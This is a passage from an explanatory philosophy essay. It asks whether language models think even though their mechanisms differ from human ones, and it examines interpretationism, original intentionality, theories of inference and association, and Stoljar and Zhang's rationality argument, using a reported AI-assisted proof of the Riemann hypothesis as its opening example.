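# Must a system think the way humans do in order to think? Mechanism, function and the denial of thought to language models

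## The argument that a different mechanism means no thinking

Large language models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are computer programs that generate text. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether these programs think. One common argument that they do not is that they work differently from human minds. This argument does not depend on how well the programs perform, so a critic can grant that a model has solved a hard problem and still deny that it did so by thinking.

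By late 2026, people who make this argument have a good deal to grant. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean's users certified the result the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and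 that several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. These checks would accept the same file whether it came from a person, a program or chance.

Some of the objections that followed have nothing to do with mechanism. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) he stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, ask whether an argument that gives people no understanding does what mathematicians want from a proof. Whatever Claude's share of the work was, some process in a computer produced it, and neither objection settles whether that process was thinking.

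### How a language model produces text

Developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a very large collection of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the network on selected examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the procedure strengthens whatever led to the attempts that earned a reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can assign the reward automatically by checking the answer or running the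 code.

A trained language model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run has a limited number of sequential steps, which restricts what the network can compute. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. This work shows that transformers cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single run, but that each extra token they generate before answering extends what they can compute.

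Everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the next token, which helps explain why intermediate text is useful. In 2022 researchers found that models gave better answers to logic and mathematics problems when prompted to "think step by step". The text a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, companies have trained "reasoning models" to write such text unprompted, sometimes at great length.

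A model may also work inside other software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the code that prepares a model's prompts, calls external tools and keeps track of the state of a task. These tools can include a proof checker. A claim that "the model" lacks some mechanism, such as a lasting memory, may therefore be true of the network alone but not of the network and its harness together.

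### Granting the result and denying the thinking

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) appeared in July, four months before the Riemann proof and soon after an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a well-known problem in geometry. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, accepted that success but disputed the explanation for it. "We are in wondrous times," he told the magazine. His working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. On this account, the chain of thought makes the model more likely to produce useful material from its training, much as muttering to oneself can jog one's memory, and the meaning of the words hardly matters.

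There is evidence for part of this argument. In 2025 Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. A New York University group had found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley estimated that between 30% and 60% of the written steps in several openly available reasoning models had minimal causal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions. These results are good reason to distrust the written steps as a record of what the network does, but they are weaker evidence about what it does instead. If a model succeeds with dots instead of words, the work that leads to the answer happens in the network's internal activity, and the dots don't show whether that work is retrieval, reasoning or something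 without a name.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI answered the critics by saying of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and pointed to the chain of thought that the company had released. OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary, so outsiders cannot judge the likeness for themselves. Bubeck also needlessly based his defense of the model's reasoning on its resemblance to ours, and did not consider that a model might reason in a way no human does.

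Kambhampati names a process that might be an alternative explanation to reasoning, but other critics argue from the difference in mechanism alone. In an essay for The Verge in November 2025, Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, pointed out that human thinking is largely independent of language and that people who have lost their language can still reason. Riley concluded that "we have little reason to believe" that better modeling of language will create intelligence to match ours, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*. Futurism's headline, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, turned this guarded claim about evidence into a claim of impossibility.

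### The premises

Riley's sentence is not enough to show that a difference in mechanism makes thinking impossible. The full argument is as follows.

- P1: Humans think by means of mechanism M.
- P2: M is part of what thinking consists in, so nothing without M thinks.
- P3: Language models lack M.
- Conclusion: Language models do not think.

A mechanism here is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce or make up some activity of the whole. M stands for different mechanisms in different critics' arguments.

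The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. P2 implies that anything that thinks has M, and P3 is the claim that language models do not have M. It follows that they do not think. The deduction does not use P1, which serves only to suggest M as a candidate requirement for thinking, because humans are the thinkers we know best.

The observation that language models "work differently" supplies only P3. Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) describes the systems as "profoundly different from humans in their underlying operation" and warns against applying to them, without reflection, the intuitions we use with each other. A reader can accept all of this without taking a view on whether the difference matters to thinking. Different mechanisms can do the same thing. Mammals take in oxygen with lungs and trout with gills, so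 lungs are not part of what it is to take in oxygen.

But premises of the same form as P2 are sometimes true. Green plants make sugar by photosynthesis, in which light drives the chemistry. A factory that made the same sugar from the same ingredients without light would not be photosynthesising, because using light is part of what photosynthesis is. So the dispute over P2 is about whether thinking is like taking in oxygen, which different organs can do in different ways, or like photosynthesis, which has to happen by a particular kind of process. We can learn a great deal about P1 from research on the human brain, and about P3 from research on language models, but we can't settle P2 without some account of what thinking is.

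If P2 has no support, the argument gives us no reason to believe that language models don't think. Its conclusion could still be true, because they might fail to think for some other reason.

### Turing's question

Alan Turing saw the difficulty in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing considered the objection that the game is unfair to machines, since a person pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow at arithmetic. He asked whether machines might also "carry out something which ought to be described as thinking but which is very ...".

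Turing called this a very strong objection but replied that if a machine can nevertheless play the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled" by it. That is reasonable for the purpose at hand, since the test's unfairness has not hurt a machine that passes. But the reply does not cover a machine that thinks in some alien way and fails, and it does not explain why passing should count as thinking when the process behind it is unlike ours. Turing had put that question aside as too meaningless to deserve discussion.

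In Turing's 1950 passage, the difference between machines and people was a reason to worry that a test might miss a thinking machine, whereas the current argument uses it to discount a machine's success. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) takes Turing's lesson to be that we should not simply assume that a machine cannot think because it is a machine. That is fair, but a defender of P2 need not assume it. The defender does need to argue that M is part of thinking. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski put the alternative well in 2023, in a remark that The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes: "if it’s not human intelligence, what is the nature of their intelligence?"

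### Causing and constituting

P2 is a claim about what constitutes thinking. Many things cause thinking or make it possible without being part of it. Suppose someone adds 27 and 38 on paper. A shopkeeper's question may have caused the sum, and a steady supply of blood to the brain makes it possible, but adding 7 and 8, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1 are stages of the adding itself.

The distinction matters because removing either a constituent of thinking or something that supports it can stop the thinking. A person adding numbers would stop if their blood supply were cut off, but the blood supply is not part of the addition. A critic who shows that people cannot think without M has not yet shown whether M is a constituent of thinking or a support that the human body happens to need.

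### Three levels of description

It also matters how a critic describes M. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system, and illustrated them with addition. The task level covers what the system computes and why. An adding system takes two numbers and gives their sum. The algorithm level covers how the system represents the numbers and the steps it uses to add them, such as working through decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers the neurons or circuits that carry out those steps. A child and a cash register can add by the same algorithm in quite different materials. Two people can also use different algorithms for the same sum, for instance if one of them rounds 38 up to 40 and subtracts 2 at the end.

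"It works differently" may therefore mean several things, and which premise needs defending depends on the level at which M is described. If M is the activity of neurons, P3 is plainly true of software on computer chips, but P2 then implies that nothing without neurons could think. That claim needs a strong defence, and functionalists, who hold that a state is mental because of its causes and effects, reject it. If M is a task, such as drawing the conclusions that one's evidence supports, P2 seems close to a truism, but P3 is in doubt because the models appear to do just that. An argument that relies on the task to make P2 plausible and on the neurons to make P3 true is invalid, because M changes meaning between the premises.

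Dellinger, in *The Thinking Machines That Weren't*, contrasts our experience of "working toward justified beliefs" with the production of a "likely chain of words". The first phrase describes what thinking is for, and the second describes the form of a model's output. A single process could fit both descriptions, so the contrast does not yet identify a mechanism that people have and models lack.

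The most interesting versions of the argument put M at the level of the algorithm. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a language model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. They think it would be competent at addition, and they use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the habit of concluding otherwise. A model that relied on a giant lookup table of particular sums and their answers would not be competent, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table. So in their view, competence depends on whether the algorithm extends to new cases, not on whether it resembles the human method.

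### Competence and performance

"Competence" here has a technical sense that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can perform well without competence, like a student who cheats, or have competence and still perform badly, like a student who knows the material but panics in the examination.

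The same can happen with a language model. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar by asking them in a prompt which was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each sentence, without asking the question. The direct comparison often gave better results. A model could therefore assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence and still do poorly when asked which sentence was better, which takes an additional skill.

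The Riemann proof is a spectacular performance, but it is less clear how far the competence behind it extends. Williams allows that whatever it takes to prove the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Further testing can answer that question, because it concerns a capability, which is what a system can do across a range of cases under suitable conditions. The argument from different mechanisms is more radical, because if P2 and P3 are true, no range of successes would show that a language model thinks.

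### Thinking and conscious experience

Whether a language model thinks is a separate question from whether it has conscious experience. In this argument, thinking includes drawing inferences, weighing evidence and working out plans. People do some of this without being aware of it, as when the solution to a problem occurs to them during a walk. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar distinction. They regard knowledge, belief and desire as states that can be understood in "metaphysically undemanding terms", and are more willing to attribute these states to language models than consciousness, for which they advise greater caution.

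Some philosophers hold that a system must be conscious to think. Their view is a version of P2 with experience in place of M, and it needs a defence like any other version. Without one, doubts about whether a model feels anything are not grounds for doubting that it can reason.

How strongly the difference between language models and people counts as evidence depends on two questions. First, is P2 justified for any mechanism that people have and language models lack? Second, must a critic identify that mechanism before denying that a model has some capability, or can the critic show that the capability is missing without knowing what M is?

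## What thinking has been said to consist in

P2, the premise that a human mechanism is part of thinking, needs an account of what thinking is. Philosophers have offered several accounts, which lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Suppose someone makes up a puzzle whose solution appears nowhere in a model's training text. Ines, Omar and Ruth each keep one pet, and the pets are a cat, a dog and a parrot. Ines is allergic to fur and keeps no animal that has any. Omar does not keep the dog. Who keeps which pet? A language model correctly answers that Ines keeps the parrot, Omar the cat and Ruth the dog. Current models solve far harder puzzles, but each step of this one is easy to see.

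Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, split the question "What is thinking?" into at least two: which mental states are thoughts, and what kinds of transition do those states figure in? In the puzzle, the first question is what would make some state of the model a thought that Ines is allergic to fur. The second is what would make the passage from that state to "Ines keeps the parrot" a piece of reasoning. Most accounts of thinking concentrate on one of these questions, so an account of one can be combined with an account of the other. Someone might hold, for instance, that a state is a belief if it helps others make sense of the system, and that a change of belief counts as thinking only if it happens by inference.

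### Being interpretable as a believer

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it is rational and has such states. In what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, an onlooker predicts a system's behaviour by working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation and expecting it to act accordingly. If these predictions are reliable over a wide range of cases, the system is a believer on Dennett's view, whether it is a person or a chess computer.

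Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to learn a stranger's language from scratch. The interpreter must assume that most of the stranger's beliefs are true and consistent with one another, since without this "charity" there is no way to tell what any of them are. Davidson was stricter than Dennett about what can have thoughts, and limited them to creatures able to interpret one another's speech. David Lewis, who was also a functionalist, asked how the physical facts about a person fix what that person believes and wants. He answered that the right assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that best satisfies constraints that include charity and rationality.

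An interpretationist who follows Dennett would say that the model in our example probably thinks. The obvious explanation of its answer is that it took Ines to be allergic to fur, knew that cats and dogs have fur, and ruled them out. But a belief should explain more than one answer. If the model believes that Ines is allergic, it should also expect her to sneeze when Ruth visits with the dog, and it should reconsider if we add that the allergy has gone. If it solved the puzzle but got all of this wrong, we would have little reason to attribute the belief to it. On this view, thinking requires no particular inner mechanism, so P2 is false whichever mechanism critics propose.

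Interpretation can be too easy. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences. If the model had given Ines the cat, we could have said that it believed cats to be hairless, or that it wanted to mislead us. Wilder proposes tying interpretation to some standard of how beliefs, statements and actions ought to fit together. People never fully meet such standards either, as Wilder concedes, but a standard at least gives researchers something specific to test. If a model describes a diagnosis as almost certain and then recommends the treatment for a different disease, it is hard to see what its stated confidence explains.

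Van Dijk (2025) gives a pragmatist version of the view in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*. If we see someone running towards a bus stop, we attribute to them a desire to catch the bus. We can then predict that they will wave to the driver, even if we know nothing about nerves and muscles. Van Dijk holds that this usefulness is enough to justify talk of mental states. Critics who say that language models lack "real" understanding seldom explain what real understanding is. Many rely on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Van Dijk replies that if a Chinese speaker took over the job, nobody outside the room could observe any difference.

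This is a weaker position than Dennett's. Dennett thought that successful interpretation makes it true that a system has beliefs, whereas van Dijk makes the attribution of mental states depend on its value to us, not on whether they are "actual properties" of the system. For a Mars rover, for example, physical models serve us better than mental ones. Different communities can then reasonably speak in different ways. Someone using a model at work may find it convenient to say that it "worked out" who has the parrot. A scientist may decline to say so because the description fits badly with theories that connect mental states to brain activity, or because it lacks the scope and simplicity that scientists want from an explanation.

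This is sensible advice on how to talk, but it doesn't settle whether the model thinks. People can find it convenient to say that a car wants a service without concluding that the car has desires. The claim that other minds are inaccessible from the outside is also hasty, because researchers can examine what happens inside a language model, in some respects more easily than they can examine a brain. That evidence is irrelevant to whether the model thinks only if inner organisation is no part of thinking, which is the point in dispute.

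In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) take ordinary talk about chatbots more literally. They treat it as an observation that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and deny that people who say so are speaking loosely or pretending. They argue from such observations, and from the ways mental states depend on each other, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. We make the same kind of report about other people all the time, so a critic who objects that "it understood" goes beyond what anyone observed needs a reason for treating the two cases differently.

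### Original and borrowed meaning

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because people use the word that way. The shopper's thought about milk does not seem to depend on a reader in the same way. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality" and say that the list has derived intentionality, while the thought has original intentionality. Searle argued that a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality. On this account, a system thinks only if some of its states are about things in their own right. "Ines keeps the parrot" means something to us, but if Searle is right, nothing in the model is about parrots, so the model has not thought about the puzzle at all.

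Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* quotes Searle's 1980 verdict that such processing has "only a syntax but no semantics". It accepts that this was arguably true of AI at the time, but argues that today's language models do have a way of connecting words to meanings. The dispute is over what such a connection requires. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the sceptical view that symbols must at some point connect to something outside language, such as perception or dealings with the physical and social world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this view in 2020 with a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and eventually impersonates one of them, although it has never encountered anything the messages are about.

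The puzzle is an awkward case for this argument. No human solver has encountered Ines either, since she does not exist. People who solve the puzzle have usually met cats, but they could also solve a version with invented words, in which everyone keeps a zib, a wug or a dax, and Ines keeps nothing with mib. They would need to understand "not" and "each" and be told that zibs and wugs have mib and daxes do not, but they would not need to know what a zib is. So even if a model's word for "cat" has no connection to cats, the model may still be able to reason with it. The sceptic can answer that a person at least understands the puzzle to be about animals of some kind, and that models lack even this. But that is a claim about all of a model's states, and a lack of acquaintance with cats is not enough to establish it.

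Philosophers disagree about what gives a state original meaning. On informational theories, a state is about whatever it carries information about. On teleological theories, it is about whatever it has the function of indicating, and on structural theories, it is about whatever it resembles in structure. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) cites work by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who argue that language models plausibly have mental representations on theories of all three kinds. They reach no firm conclusion about whether these representations amount to beliefs and desires. Anyone who wants to use original meaning as the M of P2 must therefore defend a theory of its source on which people have it and models do not.

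Some recent sceptics argue about meaning without supplying such a theory of thought. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, claim that a model's sentences could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have the right ones. They draw a conclusion about the model's words from a claim about its mind, so only their support for the claim about intentions could help show that models do not think. Consciousness would not settle the matter either, according to Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*. Krzanowski's thought experiment is about copying hieroglyphs, which a fully conscious person can do without knowing what they mean.

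### Three theories of inference

Many philosophers think that the core of thinking is inference, a move between thoughts that can be well or badly supported. In the usual example, a person thinks that it is raining and that if it is raining, the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. In someone else, the thought of rain might simply bring wet streets to mind. A theory of inference has to explain how these two cases differ.

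Boghossian (2014) uses "inference" to mean reasoning with beliefs. He requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of this. Smithies quotes this requirement and argues against it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. The requirement is appealing because it makes inference something the thinker does, which helps explain why we hold people responsible for reasoning badly. To meet it in our example, the model would have to take the allergy to count against the cat, and rule out the cat for that reason.

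It is hard to say what "taking" is. If it is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, then that belief looks like one more premise. The thinker would need another belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. *Inference and the taking condition* discusses this regress, along with the complaint that such beliefs are too sophisticated for ordinary inference, and proposes that taking is an aspect of believing something rather than a separate belief. Smithies would drop the condition altogether, arguing that it cannot plausibly account for everything we ordinarily think we know by inference.

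Boghossian's starting point, that inference is a way of forming beliefs, is also open to question, and Wright (2012) discusses it in a reply. People who work out in a logic puzzle that Ines has the parrot don't believe that she exists. They also often begin by supposing something they expect to be false, such as that Omar has the parrot, to see what follows. If these steps are inferences, a model could make them without having beliefs about Ines.

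A model's written explanation does not establish that it meets the taking condition, which requires that the support for a conclusion be the reason the thinker draws it. A model may write that the cat is ruled out because Ines is allergic, just as a person who took the allergy as a reason would, but experiments with chains of thought have shown that such sentences sometimes have little effect on the answer. A person's explanation is not conclusive either, because people sometimes give explanations that had little to do with their decisions.

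Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that inference can be quick, automatic and unconscious. Someone absorbed in a book may not consciously notice the front door opening, yet find a moment later that they believe their roommate is home. Perhaps they usually hear the landlord at the door, so they don't strongly associate the sound with the roommate, but they know the landlord is abroad. It is natural to say they inferred that it was the roommate.

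For these cases they define a "bare inferential transition". A move from state A to state B is one if it meets three conditions:

- A and B are discursive, meaning that they have parts that combine as the words of a sentence do. A picture of a banana can be cut up anywhere and each piece still shows part of the scene, but "Bananas are often yellow" divides into meaningful parts in only certain ways.
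- The architecture of the system includes a rule that applies to A and B because of how their parts fit together. The rule may depend on logical words such as "if" and "not", but not on what the rest of the thought is about.
- No other factor intervenes to produce the move.

A rule is part of a system's architecture if it describes every relevant move the system would make when nothing goes wrong. A system can therefore have a rule but often fail to follow it because of noise or damage. It can also behave as a rule requires without having it. A device with a fixed routine that leads from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" obeys a rule about rain, but it does not infer in this sense, since a logical rule would apply equally to snow.

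There is experimental evidence that people have such rules. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues in which participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, masked so that participants did not consciously see it. This made q easier to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. An association between p and q should normally work in both directions, but the logical rule only allows people to infer q from p.

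On this theory, the model inferred the answer if its internal states have parts and the arrangement of those parts led it to the conclusion. It would then do equally well with zibs and wugs. Success with invented words is good evidence for such a rule but not proof, because some other process might produce the same answers. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that transformers do not attach particular items to the slots of a general rule and have limited ability to recombine familiar parts. Those studies concern earlier models. Still, this is the most promising candidate for M so far, because it describes a definite kind of process at the level of the algorithm and does not require neurons.

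Cameron Buckner's theory requires much less. Buckner wants to allow for inference in animals and in infants who cannot yet speak. Gottlieb and colleagues explain that Buckner treats the simplest inferences as judgements that one situation is similar to others. For example, lions rarely hunt giraffes, whose kick is dangerous, but lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick them. On Buckner's view, a lioness who correctly judges from the setting whether a giraffe means danger or food has drawn an inference without following any logical rule.

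By this standard our model probably did reason. It has processed many puzzles that ask the reader to eliminate possibilities, and it treated this one in a suitably similar way. Even Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" might count as inference for Buckner if it is flexible enough. But in a logic puzzle, very similar sentences can lead to opposite answers, as "Omar keeps the dog" and "Omar does not keep the dog" do. A system that sorts them correctly must be sensitive to the difference that "not" makes wherever it appears, and its judgements of similarity then begin to look much like Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's rules.

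### Thinking by association

An associative transition depends only on a stored link between two mental states. If thinking of Paris makes you think of France, the link alone can explain it, and the link has no meaning of its own. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give the example of someone who eats a banana every morning and spends the evening before looking forward to it. After a while, "I will eat a banana tomorrow" brings on "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" by habit. The second thought follows from the first, given that bananas are yellow, but the person no longer reaches it by reasoning. So the same two thoughts can be connected by inference in one mind and by association in another, and we can't tell which from the thoughts alone.

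Gottlieb and colleagues say that association counts as thinking, since we say "that made me think of lawyers" when the word "unscrupulous" has only brought lawyers to mind. If they are right, a system could think without ever reasoning. They do not believe that the line between association and reasoning is perfectly sharp, and *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* describes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inference in words.

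The accounts give these answers for the model that solved the puzzle:

| Account | What the model needs | Did it think? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Behaviour best explained by mostly rational beliefs and desires | Yes, if its other answers fit |
| Original meaning | States that are about things without a reader's help | No for Searle, perhaps yes on other theories of meaning |
| Inference by taking | To treat the clues as support and answer because of it | Unknown, as its written explanation may not show why it answered |
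| Inference by built-in rules | Sentence-like states, and rules that respond to their structure | Depends on what is inside |
| Inference by categorisation | Flexible judgements of similarity | Probably |
| Association | Mental states joined by learned links | Yes, if links alone can produce the answer, but it did not reason |

### Stoljar and Zhang's argument from rationality

The most explicit recent denial that language models think is in Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*. Their argument does not name any human mechanism that models lack. It has two premises:

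- R1: If language models think, they are rational.
- R2: If language models think, they are not rational.
- Conclusion: Language models do not think.

The argument is valid because its premises imply that a model that thought would be both rational and not rational. In Stoljar and Zhang's sense, a thinker is rational if it makes correct inferences in most cases, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

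Gottlieb and colleagues report a defence of R2, which may seem an odd claim about a system that has just solved a logic puzzle. According to this defence, if a model had beliefs to reason from, they would be about statistical patterns among words, and facts about words are poor evidence for facts about the things the words stand for. Someone who confuses Paris, which is on the Seine, with "Paris", which has five letters, commits what philosophers call a use-mention fallacy. On this view, our model would start from something like the belief that "parrot" is a likely word after a text of this kind. That belief supports a prediction about the text but not the conclusion that Ines keeps a parrot, so a model that thought would constantly commit the fallacy.

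Everything a language model learns in its basic training comes from text, but the form in which information arrives does not determine what a belief is about. A child who reads about the Roman emperors in a book sees only ink, yet forms beliefs about emperors. Perhaps the child differs from the model because the child has other contact with people and power, but Stoljar and Zhang would then need a theory of meaning as much as Searle does. There is also evidence that training on symbols can produce states that track something beyond the symbols. Van Dijk mentions models that trained on simple lists of moves in a board game and came to represent the state of the board. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports tests on tasks resembling invented languages, and finds explanations that refer to meaning substantially more convincing than explanations based on surface patterns alone.

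Stoljar and Zhang also concede, by Gottlieb and colleagues' account, that a model's conclusions might be about words as well. They think this does little to support the view that models think, since the model's correct inferences would then concern only tokens. But the concession would be serious, because a model that reasoned correctly about tokens in most cases would be rational by their own definition, and R2 would be false. They could reply that they are interested only in thinking about the world, but then their argument shows at most that models do not think about the world, and leaves open whether they think about text.

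R1 is less obvious than it looks. Stoljar and Zhang accept that people make systematic errors, and intend R1 to hold only by and large. They do not claim that it is true by definition or necessarily true. They ask us to consider a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, so that we cannot find a single case in which one of its beliefs supports another. They say it would be better to assume that this is not a thinker than that it is one who is "in this egregious sense irrational".

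Davidson would have agreed, because his principle of charity requires an interpreter to find a stranger mostly reasonable. But although charity supports R1, it is hard to reconcile with R2. The model's answer is reasonable if its beliefs are about pets and absurd if they are about word frequencies, so a charitable interpreter should take them to be about pets. Stoljar and Zhang would therefore need to defend R1 in some other way, or explain why charity does not extend to what the model's beliefs are about.

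### Whether bad reasoning is still reasoning

Gottlieb and colleagues reject R1. They argue that an irrational system makes incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and that making inferences is thinking. They conclude that anything irrational thinks. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework does not decide that the student made no inference.

All three theories of inference agree that a bad inference is still an inference. A person who takes a poor reason for a good one has still taken it as a reason, much as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. If a system had a bad rule in its architecture, such as one that leads from "if p then q" and "q" to "p", it would follow that rule just as other systems follow good ones. If a storm has covered the riverbed with slightly too little sand to trap a giraffe, a lioness who fails to notice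 gets kicked in the head, but she has made the same kind of judgement as on a successful day.

This establishes that any particular inference can be bad. It doesn't automatically follow that all of a thinker's inferences can be bad, as in Stoljar and Zhang's example. A chess player can make an illegal move by mistake, but someone whose every move is illegal is probably not playing chess. Whether inference is like chess in this respect depends on the theory. A system whose only rule was a bad one would reason badly every time and still meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions. On Davidson's view there could be no such reasoner, because nothing would determine what it believed. Stoljar and Zhang could therefore keep R1 by rejecting the theory of built-in rules, but they would have to argue against that theory, not just appeal to what seems "better to assume".

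Cappelen and Dever make a related complaint about what they call the Performance–Existence Fallacy, which is treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and invent things, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Aliens with perfect recall would be unfair to conclude that we have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. This is a good reply to people who argue from chatbots' mistakes, but it does not answer Stoljar and Zhang, who allow for mistakes and whose case for R2 would be the same if a model never gave a wrong answer.

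"Not rational" can also mean what philosophers call arational, which describes things to which standards of good reasoning do not apply. A rock, for example, is neither rational nor irrational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether such standards apply to language models, focusing on the requirement that beliefs be coherent. If the standards do not apply, two contradictory answers from a model are a product defect rather than a failure of reason. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a mind that worked entirely by association would be arational and still have trains of thought, contrary to the usual assumption that arational things do not think.

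### Testing for association by changing the system

That is what they believe language models are like, if the models have minds at all. They do not argue that models have mental states. Their claim is about the transitions between a model's thoughts, and they distinguish it from the trivial claim that a neural network consists of weighted connections. A network of such connections might carry out inferences, as brains presumably do. They propose to test their claim by looking at what can change the transitions.

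The distinction between association and inference comes from psychology. Associations do not respond to reasons. If you eat lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and then get sick, the smell may nauseate you for years, even if you learn that someone had poisoned that portion. Associations weaken through extinction, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell after hearing it many times without getting food. They also change through counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to something, as when an electric collar teaches a dog to stay away from the edge of a yard it used to run across. Inferences, however, can change in response to reasons. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that if you learned that bananas are really red, and that you had been the victim of an elaborate prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana.

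Under this test, a transition is therefore associative if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it and giving reasons cannot. The word "directly" excludes interventions such as brain surgery, which could disrupt transitions of any kind. Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing what a language model does.

They argue that further training on text is a form of extinction. They imagine a model trained only on Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always continues "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the model gradually stops producing "furiously" and may produce "peacefully" instead. Fine-tuning on human ratings resembles counterconditioning. A model that has learned from internet forums to reply "that's a stupid question" receives low scores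 for it and eventually stops. Changing a setting such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks the next token, affects all of a model's outputs at once. They compare this to electrodes that put thoughts of food into your mind whenever you do mathematics, and set such changes aside as indirect.

These comparisons are fair, but they don't show that the transitions are associative. Training changes whatever produces the output. A teacher can use praise and repetition to correct a child's faulty method of subtraction, but the child was still following a method. The test allows for this by counting a transition as associative only if reasons cannot change it. So the whole case depends on the fourth kind of intervention, talking to the model.

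### Giving the model a reason

Suppose the model first answers that Ines keeps the cat, and the user objects that cats have fur and Ines is allergic to it. The model then rules out the cat, gives Ines the parrot and changes Omar's pet to match. One sentence changed the answer at once by supplying a relevant fact. On the face of it, this does not happen with the lutefisk.

Gottlieb and colleagues recognise that this is the hardest case for them, and they add a further difficulty, in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a new pattern from its input. Given examples that pair 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model will pair 4 with 9, as if it had found the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this looks like real learning and not much like associative learning. They still deny that conversation changes a model rationally, and give two arguments.

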